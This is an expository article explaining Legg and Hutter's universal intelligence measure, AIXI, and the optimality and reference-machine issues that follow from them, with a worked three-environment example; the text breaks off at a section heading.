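# The Legg–Hutter universal intelligence measure and its role in AI risk arguments

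## What Legg and Hutter set out to define

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition of intelligence that applies to people, animals and machines. Their measure gives any agent, meaning anything that perceives and acts, a single number. This number is the sum of the rewards the agent can expect across all environments that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. They also summarized the idea in one sentence, which describes intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. Writers on the risks of advanced AI have drawn on both the sentence and the formula, often to explain what they mean by a machine far more intelligent than any human.

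Legg and Hutter wanted a scale that could measure the intelligence of a fly, a chess program and a machine far more capable than humans. IQ is unsuitable because it scores people relative to other people. The original version divided a child's mental age, as estimated from a test, by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern tests fit the raw results to a bell curve with a mean of 100. Relative scoring works poorly for machines because some may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and an unchanged program's score would fall as other machines improved.

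IQ tests also assume that the test-taker can do more than answer IQ questions, which is true of humans but may not be true of software. Legg and Hutter's companion survey, *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), points out that a program built only to continue number sequences and match shapes might earn a respectable score but be nearly useless at anything else. Chen's *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) complains that the media still rate AI systems by IQ tests and college entrance exams.

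The other familiar measure is the Turing test, which Alan Turing described in 1950. If human judges cannot tell a machine from a person in typed conversation, the machine counts as intelligent. This tests likeness to humans, so to pass, a machine has to hide its fast arithmetic and fake some typing errors. At least one human has failed because a judge thought no human being would know that much about Shakespeare. The test also has only two outcomes, so it cannot distinguish a fly from a chess program, since both fail. Legg and Hutter concluded in the abstract *A Formal Definition of Intelligence for Artificial Systems* that the test is useful only for agents near the human level. They also objected that machines were too far from passing for the test to guide research, but that objection is now dated.

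### From some seventy definitions to one sentence

For a more general notion they went to the people who had already tried to define intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, printed 71 attempts: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists, and 18 from AI researchers, including one of their own. The wording varies a great deal. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, wrote of judgement and good sense, Lewis Terman of abstract thinking, and Edwin Boring declared that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter nevertheless found three features that kept coming back. Intelligence belongs to an individual who interacts with some surroundings. It has to do with succeeding at a goal. And it depends on how well the individual adapts to different goals and surroundings,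 including ones that nobody could have anticipated. They combined these into an informal definition, which treats intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

They deliberately left a list of mental abilities out of their definition. A well-known statement signed by 52 experts mentions reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and learning from experience. Legg and Hutter reply that an agent without one of these would do worse in some environments, so their definition already covers them, along with any useful capacity that humans lack. Legg told the French journalist Fievet that human intelligence is a specific case of a more global concept (*Measuring the intelligence of a machine*, 2005).

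The definition also leaves out efficiency. Several AI researchers had defined intelligence as making good use of limited time and computing power. Legg and Hutter argue that if such limits are a fact of nature, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If they are not, Legg and Hutter think including them would be wrong, since it would be odd to deny that a highly capable machine is intelligent because it ran on very powerful hardware. Nor would anyone call a rat with human-level problem-solving more intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller. They regard intelligence per unit of computation as a key goal for the field, but not as part of what "intelligence" means.

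The survey gives the sentence less support than a reader might expect from 71 definitions. *Universal Intelligence* leads up to the sentence with only ten, which Legg and Hutter picked because, in their view, these took a similar perspective. Their 2006 paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, had drawn the same sentence from six definitions, and their 2005 paper, *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, had already used it with "general ability" in place of "ability". The survey makes a decent case that the sentence is a mainstream reading of "intelligence", but it does not show that experts converged on it, and Legg and Hutter expected some researchers to object.

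### Criteria for a measure

A sentence cannot rank two programs. In going from the sentence to a measure, Legg and Hutter judged their own proposal and its rivals by a list of requirements, some of which they carried over from psychological testing. The ones that matter most for later disputes are these:

- A valid measure captures intelligence itself, and not some related quantity or only a part of it.
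- An informative one gives a number, or perhaps several, on an absolute scale, so that anyone can compare many agents directly.
- It should have a wide range, from very low intelligence up to superhuman levels.
- It should be general enough for everything "from a fly to a machine learning algorithm".
- It should be unbiased, favouring no culture or species.
- It should be formal, which ideally means mathematics that leaves no room for misreading.
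- It should be practical: people can run it quickly and automatically.

They also wanted a measure that takes account of learning over time and needs no human judges.

The demands for generality and practicality conflict, and Legg and Hutter chose generality. Nobody can compute their formula exactly, and they present it as a definition of intelligence, leaving a workable test to later research. They defend this choice by comparison with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random when it has no significant regularity of any kind, which no finite set of checks can establish. If "random" instead meant "passes these particular checks", someone could construct a thoroughly regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to define the concept cleanly and keep improving the tests. That seems right as far as it goes, but it makes validity especially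 important. With no scores to check against experience, the case for the formula depends on how faithfully it translates their informal definition of intelligence, and on whether that definition was a good one.

### Agents, environments and reward

Legg and Hutter begin the translation by splitting the sentence into an agent, an environment and a goal. The agent sends actions to the environment, which sends perceptions back. An environment can be as large as a whole world or as small as a game of tic-tac-toe.

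Goals are harder to fit in, because the agent has to find out what its goal is. Building the goal in would tie each agent to a single one. Explaining it in words works only if the agent understands language, so it would fail even with a dog or a cat. Animal researchers use food as a reward instead, and Legg and Hutter do much the same. Each perception has two parts, an observation and a number called the reward, which indicates how good the agent's current situation is. The agent's task is always to collect as much reward as it can, but what earns reward differs between environments, so the goal is part of the environment. This is the standard setup in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. Its drawback, familiar from work with animals, is that a poor result can mean either that the subject could not do the task or that it never worked out what the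 task was.

Agent and environment take turns. The environment sends an observation *o* and a reward *r*, the agent answers with an action *a*, and the exchange builds up a history:

$$o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 o_3 r_3 a_3 \ldots$$

An agent, or policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action based on the history so far. An environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward based on the history so far. Neither definition restricts how the rule is carried out, so a human pressing keys on a keyboard qualifies as an agent.

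Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which two 50-cent coins are tossed and the player guesses, before they settle, whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is always to guess 1. But the coins may be biased. If each lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, two heads is the most likely result, and a player who keeps count will notice and switch to guessing 2. Always guessing 1 is therefore mediocre in many similar games, which is why the informal definition covers a wide range of environments.

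### Simplicity and the length of programs

There are infinitely many possible environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter choose the weights by considering the agent's position. An agent does not know which environment it is in, and many different explanations will fit whatever it has observed so far. The usual advice in that position is to follow Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data.

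Ordinary intelligence tests already depend on this. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10, on the rule that the *k*th number is 2*k*. Yet the polynomial

$$2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$$

also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, and its fifth value is 58. There is no magic in it. The polynomial is 2*k* plus 2(*k*−1)(*k*−2)(*k*−3)(*k*−4), and the added product is zero for each of the first four numbers. Change the multiplier in front of the product and the fifth number can be almost anything. The data alone do not favour 10, and examiners who mark it correct are rewarding the use of the razor.

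Occam's razor can also lead an agent to disaster. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks a player "Yes or no?" about each in turn. The player gets a note for each yes. By the thirteenth round, any sensible player is answering yes every time, unaware that the questioner will shoot them if they say yes in that round. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. A measure of intelligence should therefore reward using the razor on average, over many environments, even though it sometimes fails.

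This requires a numerical measure of simplicity, which the theory of computation provides. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine when given the right program, which is a string of bits. Kolmogorov complexity is defined relative to one chosen universal machine, called the reference machine. An object's Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine produce that object.

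A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print a zero and repeat the step a trillion times. A random string of the same length almost certainly has no such program, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Among all strings of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's later exposition of his theory, states that the shortest description of an irregular string is the string itself. The same idea extends to environments. An environment is a rule, and if a computer can follow the rule, some shortest program describes it. In the formula, each additional bit in that program halves the environment's weight.

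No general procedure computes *K*. A search can find shorter and shorter programs for a string, but in general it cannot establish that the latest one is the shortest. The value of *K* also depends on the reference machine. A translation program of fixed length lets one universal machine imitate another, so switching machines adds at most that length to any *K*. Legg and Hutter concede, however, that a different reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher.

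### From an ordering to a score

Legg and Hutter's papers move from expert definitions to a one-sentence definition and then to the formula, but the mathematics is older than the sentence. In April 2000 Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, observed that intelligence comes in degrees, from crystals through viruses and apes to humans and possibly AI systems, and that the best one could hope for was an ordering. His "intelligence order relation" ranks one agent at least as high as another if it can expect at least as much reward after every possible history, on a weighting that favours simple environments. The highest-ranked agent is AIXI, an ideal agent of Hutter's own design that no computer can run. Requiring this after every possible history is so strict that two agents that each do better after different histories can't be ranked. The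 later measure gives each agent a single number, so any two can be compared. It appeared in a two-page paper in 2005 and a longer one in 2006, which calls it a variant of the order relation, and Legg and Hutter published the full account online in November 2007. This history doesn't count against the formula, but it makes the fit between formula and sentence weak evidence for either, because Legg and Hutter already had the core of the mathematics when they chose the words.

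Later papers have not always used the sentence and the formula together. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) lists the sentence first among five established definitions and proceeds without the mathematics. *Research Community Perspectives* (2025), a survey of what researchers mean by intelligence, cites Legg's work for adaptability, one of several criteria. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes both the sentence and the formula, and endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) appeals to the score, but mainly for the idea of a continuum, which it uses to justify leaving the thresholds for human-level and superhuman AI imprecise.

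## How the score is calculated and which agent maximises it

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The score, written Υ (upsilon), is calculated over a set of environments, *E*. For each environment μ in the set, the formula multiplies the total reward the agent can expect there, *V*, by the environment's weight, $2^{-K(\mu)}$, and then adds up the products.

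### Adding up reward over time

An interaction can go on forever, which makes "total reward" ambiguous. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step and sticks with it. A second agent explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 steps the second is ahead, with 936 to about 900. Which agent did better depends on how much early reward matters compared with late reward. If both continue forever, both totals are infinite.

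The usual remedy is discounting, which keeps the total finite by multiplying a reward *i* steps in the future by γ to the power of *i*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it is ten steps ahead and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps ahead. But an agent that discounts at this rate effectively plans only about 20 steps ahead, and Legg and Hutter object that for every such horizon, some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead, for example, is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They also wanted a single measure of intelligence, and discounting would give a different one for each γ. They considered dividing the *i*th reward by *i*² instead, which makes an agent's horizon grow in proportion to its age. They suggest that people seem to do something similar, since someone aged *k* rarely plans more than *k* years ahead.

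In the end they chose something simpler, and admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

The bold **E** means the expected value, an average over all the ways the interaction could go. The formula needs no discount because each environment already determines how much early and late rewards count. One environment might give nearly all its reward in the first few steps, while another might give none until step one million. An environment that gives the same positive reward at every step forever is excluded.

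A cap on total reward is easy to impose in a game but seems an odd thing to require of the universe. Legg and Hutter answered this objection in their 2006 paper. They argue that the universe contains no rewards, because reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, like the pain a person feels on touching something hot. In their view, the most accurate model would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that observes the environment and gives the agent rewards. The cap would then apply to the goal system. For convenience, they made the goal system part of the environment. They kept it out of the agent because the agent could otherwise give itself the maximum reward.

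### Which environments count, and for how much

Legg and Hutter wanted *E* to be as broad as possible, but they limited it to computable environments, in which a program can calculate the probabilities of the next observation and reward. Without this limit, *E* would contain uncountably many environments, and some would have no finite description. No computer could test an agent in those, and most environments in the larger set would have little structure for an agent to learn.

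The restriction to computable environments still allows for chance. A typical endless series of coin tosses is not computable, but a simple program can state that heads and tails each have a probability of one half. Legg and Hutter also note that there is no evidence that the physical universe falls outside the set of computable environments.

The set of environments is still infinite, so equal weights cannot distinguish between agents. Infinitely many environments give the full reward of 1 whatever the agent does, so any equal positive weight, however small, would give every agent an infinite score. A weight of zero would give them all a score of zero. The weights therefore have to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite.

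No score can exceed 1 because the weights in the formula add up to at most 1. This follows from the fact that the reference machine accepts no program that is the beginning of another program. If the machine's input came from coin tosses, one bit per toss, the chance that the tosses would spell out a particular program of *n* bits would be $2^{-n}$. At most one program could come up, since none is the beginning of another, so the chances for all programs add up to at most 1, and therefore so do the weights.

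Many other weightings have a finite sum. Legg and Hutter chose this one because it rewards the use of Occam's razor, even though it depends on the reference machine.

Harder environments do not necessarily count for more in the score, and an environment's complexity is not a measure of its difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that needs a long program because it has a rich set of relationships between actions and observations, but that always gives the maximum reward. It is very complex, yet as easy as possible, since an agent that does nothing is already optimal. On their account, a problem is difficult if its simplest good solution is complex.

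The measure gives simpler environments more weight because Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between hypotheses, and an agent's hypotheses are about the whole environment, including parts that turn out not to affect reward. An environment that always gives the maximum reward adds the same amount to every agent's score, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

### An example with three environments

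Nobody can compute *K* in general, so the complexities in this example are invented. The example includes only three environments, the first two adapted from Legg and Hutter. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and the reward at step *k* follows the action at step *k*.

| Environment | *K* | Weight | Reward at step *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate | 8 | 1/256 | $2^{-k}$ if the action differs from the previous one, otherwise nothing |
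| Slide | 10 | 1/1,024 | At the bottom of a playground slide, $2^{-(k+4)}$ for resting (0) and nothing for climbing (1). At the top, $2^{-k}$ for either action, and the agent slides back down |
| Stay | 12 | 1/4,096 | $2^{-k}$ for action 0, nothing for action 1 |

The first agent plays 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. In Alternate, its first action earns nothing because no action precedes it, but every later action earns a reward, for a total of 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. In Slide, it climbs on odd steps and slides down on even ones, earning 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. In Stay, it also earns rewards only on even steps, so its total is again 1/3.

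An agent that chooses at random expects half of the available reward in Alternate and Stay, which comes to 1/4 and 1/2. Slide takes a little algebra. Call its expected total there *x*. Half the time the agent rests, earns 1/32 and is back in the same position one step later, when all rewards are half as large. Otherwise it climbs, earns nothing, then earns 1/4 on the way down, and is back in the same position two steps later, when all rewards are a quarter as large. So

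$$x = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{32} + \tfrac{x}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{x}{4}\right)$$

which gives *x* = 9/40. An agent that always plays 0 earns nothing in Alternate, 1/16 in Slide and the full 1 in Stay. Multiplying by the weights and adding up gives the scores:

| Agent | Alternate | Slide | Stay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.00236 |
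| Random | 1/4 | 9/40 | 1/2 | 0.00132 |
| Always plays 0 | 0 | 1/16 | 1 | 0.00031 |

More than four-fifths of the top score comes from Alternate. The agent that always plays 0 has a perfect result in Stay, but Stay's weight is so small that this adds only 0.00024 to the agent's score. With equal weights, this agent would have beaten the random agent, so the ranking depends on the weights as well as on how the agents perform.

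None of these agents learns. A better agent plays 0 first and looks at its reward, which is 0 in Alternate, 1/32 in Slide and 1/2 in Stay. It can then identify its environment and play the best actions from then on. It still gets the most possible in Alternate (1/2) and Stay (1), but in Slide it gets about 0.198 instead of 1/3 because it rested on the first step. Its score is 0.00239, the highest that any agent can reach with these three environments. An agent that already knew its environment could do better, but the formula scores agents that have to find out which environment they are in.

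### How simple agents rank

Legg and Hutter considered a series of simple agents to check that the full formula ranks them sensibly. An agent that picks its actions at random is the least intelligent of those not trying to do badly. Its score is low but not zero, because some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, also scores very low. It would do extremely well in the environment that represents chess, but that environment has a small weight. If the shortest program for it had 1,000 bits, the weight would be below $10^{-300}$. In all other environments, Deep Blue would miss even trivial patterns. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

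The next agent keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action under each observation. When it meets a familiar observation, it takes the action with the best record nine times out of ten and a random action otherwise. Legg and Hutter rank it above both the random agent and Deep Blue because almost every environment has some structure that such a table can capture.

The first version of the agent cannot solve Alternate, where the right action depends on the agent's own previous action. A second version can, because it keeps statistics on the last two actions, observations and rewards. Both versions fail in Slide, because they consider only the next reward, and resting gives a slightly larger one than climbing. A third version adds up its estimates for the next two rewards, which is enough to make climbing the better choice. Legg and Hutter conclude that the score rises with each improvement.

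Legg and Hutter argue for this ordering but do not calculate it. They reason that each new agent can adapt to every regularity that the previous one could, and to others. That is true in the long run, but a bigger table takes longer to fill, and the score depends on when rewards arrive. In Alternate and Slide the rewards halve at every step, so less than a five-hundredth of the total is left after ten steps. An agent that needs twenty steps to fill its table will learn the pattern too late to benefit from it. The ordering seems plausible for environments that give their rewards slowly, but it isn't a theorem, and Legg and Hutter say it is usually hard to establish which of two more complex agents scores higher.

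Legg and Hutter also declined to guess how a human would score. A person should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the senses, which would be little help in an arbitrary computable environment. They wondered whether people might score no higher than some machine learning algorithms, and thought experiments would be needed to find out.

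### One environment that combines all the others

Υ can also be read as the agent's expected reward when a lottery picks its environment at the start and the agent doesn't learn the result. The lottery picks each environment μ with probability $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so the expected reward is the agent's reward in each environment multiplied by that probability, summed over all environments. If the probabilities add up to less than 1, the lottery may pick nothing, and the agent then gets no reward.

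The lottery and the environment it selects can also count as a single environment, called a mixture and written ξ. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, put the point in one line:

$$\Upsilon_{\xi}(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} w_{\mu} V^{\pi}_{\mu} = V^{\pi}_{\xi}$$

Here *w* stands for the weights. Like any environment, the mixture gives probabilities for the next observation and reward, and its predictions change as evidence comes in. In the three-environment example, the odds of Alternate, Slide and Stay start at 16 to 4 to 1. If the agent plays 0 and earns 1/32, the mixture gives Slide a probability of 1 from then on.

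So a measure of success across a wide range of environments is also a measure of success in one particular environment. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) proved in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* that any such measure, not only one with Legg and Hutter's weights, equals performance in some single environment, up to a constant factor and under mild technical conditions.

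Υ is general because of how it spreads weight across environments, and because an agent in the mixture has to work out which environment it is in. Summing over many environments does not by itself make a measure general. If nearly all the weight were on chess, the formula would look the same but would amount to a chess rating.

Alexander and colleagues also mixed agents, using a method modelled on sortition, the ancient Athenian practice of choosing officials by lot. One of several agents is picked at random at the start and acts for the whole interaction. In any environment, the mixture's expected reward is the average of its members' expected rewards, weighted by their chances of being picked. Its score is therefore the same weighted average of their scores.

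In the formal theory, an agent is a rule from histories to action probabilities, with no private memory to store the result of a draw. The mixed agent therefore uses its past actions as evidence of which member it is. It starts with the lottery's probability for each member, updates these according to how likely each member was to have acted as it has so far, and uses the updated probabilities to choose its next action. Alexander and colleagues proved that this gives the same expected rewards as a real draw.

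A mixture that draws one agent at random at the start can therefore never score higher than its best member or lower than its worst. For example, an even mixture of the agent that plays 1, 0, 1, 0 and the agent that always plays 0 scores 0.00133, halfway between their scores. This limit does not apply to agents that cooperate or share what they learn. The agent that opens with 0 and then plays whatever suits its environment scores higher than any of the three fixed agents.

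The result also shows that an agent gains nothing by acting randomly. Suppose that at some point an agent plays 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. It is an even mixture of two other agents, one that uses probabilities of 0.61 and 0.39 at that point and one that uses 0.59 and 0.41. Its score is the average of theirs, so it cannot be higher than both. Alexander and colleagues conclude that any agent that scores strictly higher than all others close to it must be deterministic, at least in every situation it can reach.

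### AIXI

If the score is the value in one environment, the best agent is the one that acts optimally in that environment. This is AIXI. At each step it considers every computable environment, weighted by simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far, and then every possible future, and it picks the action with the highest expected reward. If the agent looks ahead to step *m*, its choice at step *t* is

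$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{o_t r_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left(r_t + \cdots + r_m\right) \, \xi(o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m \mid a_1 \ldots a_m)$$

In this version, each action comes just before the resulting observation and reward. The formula works backwards from the last step. Each "max" represents the agent choosing the best available action, and each sum averages over the environment's possible responses. The final term is the probability that the mixture assigns to the whole sequence of observations and rewards, given the actions.

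The agent that starts with 0 in the three-environment example is a small-scale version of AIXI. Starting with 0 earns it less reward if it is in Slide but more if it is in Stay, and with the example's weights the gain is slightly larger than the loss. AIXI makes this kind of trade-off across infinitely many environments.

AIXI thus has the highest possible score, so *From AGI to ASI* treats the theory built around it as the endpoint of a scale of machine intelligence. But AIXI's top score follows from the definitions, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from Hutter's earlier ranking of agents, which he had designed to match AIXI. Leike (2016) calls the result unsurprising for much the same reason in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. The score is therefore not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent or that Υ measures intelligence.

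No computer can run AIXI, because it needs *K*, which no program can compute. Legg and Hutter add that even if *K* were known, calculating the expected rewards accurately would be infeasible. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter asked whether a program could at least approximate AIXI. Some uncomputable functions are still "limit computable", which means a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, since otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research.

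AIXI as Hutter defined it is not limit computable, for two reasons. One is that two actions can have exactly the same value. AIXI may take either, but a program that follows its rule exactly has to determine whether there is a tie, and ever closer estimates of two equal numbers never establish that they are equal. The other is that Hutter's definition of value over an infinite future counted only interactions that never end. Leike and Hutter changed that definition and obtained a limit computable agent whose expected reward is within a small margin of the best.

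Ordinary computer programs can also get arbitrarily close to AIXI's top score, at least if the measure uses discounting, as it does in Leike and Hutter's paper on universal priors. Such a program needs only a table of what AIXI would do in the first *k* steps, because with a large enough *k* the discounted rewards after that hardly matter. These tables have little practical use. If ten combinations of observation and reward are possible at each step, a table for 20 steps needs about $10^{20}$ entries, and no general procedure can fill them in exactly.

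### What AIXI's optimality amounts to

Hutter and others tried to show that AIXI is optimal in ways that don't simply restate its definition. In 2002 Hutter proved that it is "Pareto optimal", meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter showed that in the class of all computable environments, every agent is Pareto optimal, however bad it is. To dominate an agent, a rival must act differently from it at some point. Some environment leads both to that point, then gives the maximum reward forever to whichever acts like the first agent and nothing to the other. The first agent does better there, so the rival doesn't dominate it. A related property, "balanced" Pareto optimality, compares agents by their weighted sum over environments, and Leike proved that it is equivalent to having the highest Υ.

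In 2007, Legg and Hutter cited a stronger result, that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent could do so, and concluded that agents with very high universal intelligence are extremely powerful. The underlying theorem applies only to classes of environments in which a single agent can become optimal in all of them, which, as Leike and Hutter point out, excludes the class of all computable environments. It covers ergodic Markov decision processes, provided the agent looks further and further ahead as time goes on. In these environments, the next observation and reward depend only on the current situation and action, and no mistake is permanent because the agent can always get back to where it was.

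AIXI learns to predict what it observes, and its estimate of the reward it will get from its own policy converges to the true value. This convergence covers only the actions AIXI takes, so it may never learn what reward it would have received by acting differently.

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment, it eventually does as well as an agent that knew the environment all along. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) distinguishes a strong and a weak version of this property. In the strong version, the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best possible one shrinks to zero. In the weak version, the gap shrinks to zero only on average, so the agent may keep making mistakes as long as they become rare enough. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets the weak version. *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*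 (Orseau, 2010) showed that it does not, and extended the result to every agent that maximises expected reward under a fixed prior. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key step in the proof is to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

A small change to the three-environment example shows how this can happen. If the program for Stay is one bit longer, its *K* is 13 and its weight is halved. Starting with 0 then scores 0.00227, while playing 1, 0, 1, 0 forever scores 0.00232, the highest score any agent can get.

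Now suppose the agent is actually in Stay. On the third step it plays 1, earns nothing, and can rule out Alternate. But as long as it keeps playing 1, 0, 1, 0, it cannot distinguish Slide from Stay, because both pay nothing on odd steps and $2^{-k}$ on even ones. Playing 0 on a single odd step would tell them apart, but it would also lose some reward in Slide, which the agent considers eight times as likely as Stay. The expected gain from the test therefore never exceeds the expected loss, so the agent keeps alternating and collects a third of the reward it could have earned.

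The agent has made no error here. It has the highest score available and balances the value of information against the reward lost in gathering it exactly as the weights require. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a 2020 paper on the dangers of exploration, gives a similar example in which a Bayesian agent explores early and then stops, because further exploration is too unlikely to make up for the reward it would forgo.

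Asymptotic optimality is a very demanding standard, though, and AIXI isn't the only agent that fails it. Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for any computable discount function, no agent meets the strong version in all computable environments. Suppose an environment has two actions, "up", which always gives a reward of 1/2, and "down", which gives none. An agent that meets the strong version there must eventually stop playing long runs of "down". A second environment is identical except that, after that point, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 at every later step. The agent never plays such a run, so it never gets the higher reward and fails the strong version in the second environment.

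No computable agent meets even the weak version, because for any such agent there is an environment that runs a copy of the agent's program and gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the agent is about to take. Some incomputable agents meet the weak version with ordinary discounting, but for certain other discounts no agent does.

The agents that succeed do so by exploring more than AIXI would. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes two. BayesExp behaves like AIXI until it expects to learn more than a set amount by exploring, then spends a while seeking only information. Thompson sampling picks an environment at random, weighted by its current probability, acts for a while as if it were the true one, then picks again. In the modified example, a Thompson sampling agent would eventually act as if it were in Stay, play 0 on an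 odd step, and learn that it was in Stay. Leike proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal even in environments that involve chance, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names it as a remedy for AIXI's shortcoming.

By definition, neither agent can have a higher Υ than AIXI. Eventually mastering whatever environment it is in does not raise an agent's score if learning to do so loses too much reward in the environments that carry more weight. Whether that is a defect depends on how much harm exploration can do. BayesExp has to try actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous, and for this reason Leike and Hutter doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is a good standard either. An agent can even satisfy it by walking into an inescapable trap, because no action after that would earn more reward.

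## How the choice of reference machine changes the ranking

The weights in the formula depend on the reference machine, much as the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter's definition works with any universal machine and does not determine which one to use.

### What the invariance theorem protects

Suppose *U* and *V* are universal machines, and the translator program that lets *U* imitate *V* is *c* bits long. Then

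$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

for every object *x*. A translator in the other direction limits $K_V$ in the same way. This is the invariance theorem: changing the machine shifts complexities by at most a constant, which is the same for every object. Since each bit halves a weight, a shift of *c* bits changes a weight by a factor of $2^c$.

The constant can be enormous. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller starts with an ordinary universal machine and a string of a million random bits, which almost certainly has no short program. He then defines a second machine that prints this string if its program is the single bit 0, and if its program starts with 1, runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is also universal, since it can run any of the ordinary machine's programs with one extra bit. But on this machine the string's complexity is 1 bit instead of about a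 million.

The theorem still limits how much the choice of machine can harm prediction. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method that AIXI extends to agents, considers every computable explanation of a sequence, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and drops those that the data contradict. If the sequence follows a computable rule, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the machine therefore raises this limit by at most a constant, however long the sequence runs. On Müller's second machine, a predictor initially gives the million-bit string a probability of more than one half. If the real sequence is different, the predictor permanently rules out that string at the first bit that differs.

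This only helps in the long run, and Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a sufficiently poor machine can make the bound on errors arbitrarily large. Still, according to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists in this field treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant, and their theorems hold for every universal machine.

Rankings of agents don't have this protection. The order would stay the same if every weight changed by the same factor, but the theorem allows one environment's weight to rise a thousandfold while another's falls. If the translators are *c* and *d* bits long, the theorem guarantees that one agent stays ahead of another only if its score is more than $2^{c+d}$ times as high. In the three-environment example, the best of the three fixed agents scored less than eight times as much as the worst, so the theorem doesn't guarantee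 the order of any two of them once the translators total three bits.

A predictor that uses a poor reference machine makes some early errors, but these matter less as data accumulate. An agent may learn from data too, but the data never correct the weights in its score, which are the ones the machine assigned to environments before the agent's first step.

### The three environments on another machine

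In the earlier example, Stay had a complexity of 12 bits and a weight of 1/4,096. Suppose another machine has a 4-bit program for Stay, and still needs 8 bits for Alternate and 10 for Slide. Stay's weight is now 1/16, and the scores change as follows:

| Agent | Score with Stay at 12 bits | Score with Stay at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Plays 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0.00236 | 0.0231 |
| Random | 0.00132 | 0.0324 |
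| Always plays 0 | 0.00031 | 0.0626 |
| Opens with 0, then adapts | 0.00239 | 0.0646 |

Each agent earns the same in each environment as before, but the order of the first three has reversed. A smaller change would also have reversed it: with an 8-bit program for Stay, the agent that always plays 0 beats the other two, and with a 7-bit program the order of all three reverses.

The adaptive agent ranks first on both machines because it loses little reward while identifying its environment. This fits Legg and Hutter's expectation that switching from one simple machine to another would have only a minor effect for highly intelligent agents. But the example leaves out environments where a wrong first move can lose all of the reward.

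### Giving one environment half the weight

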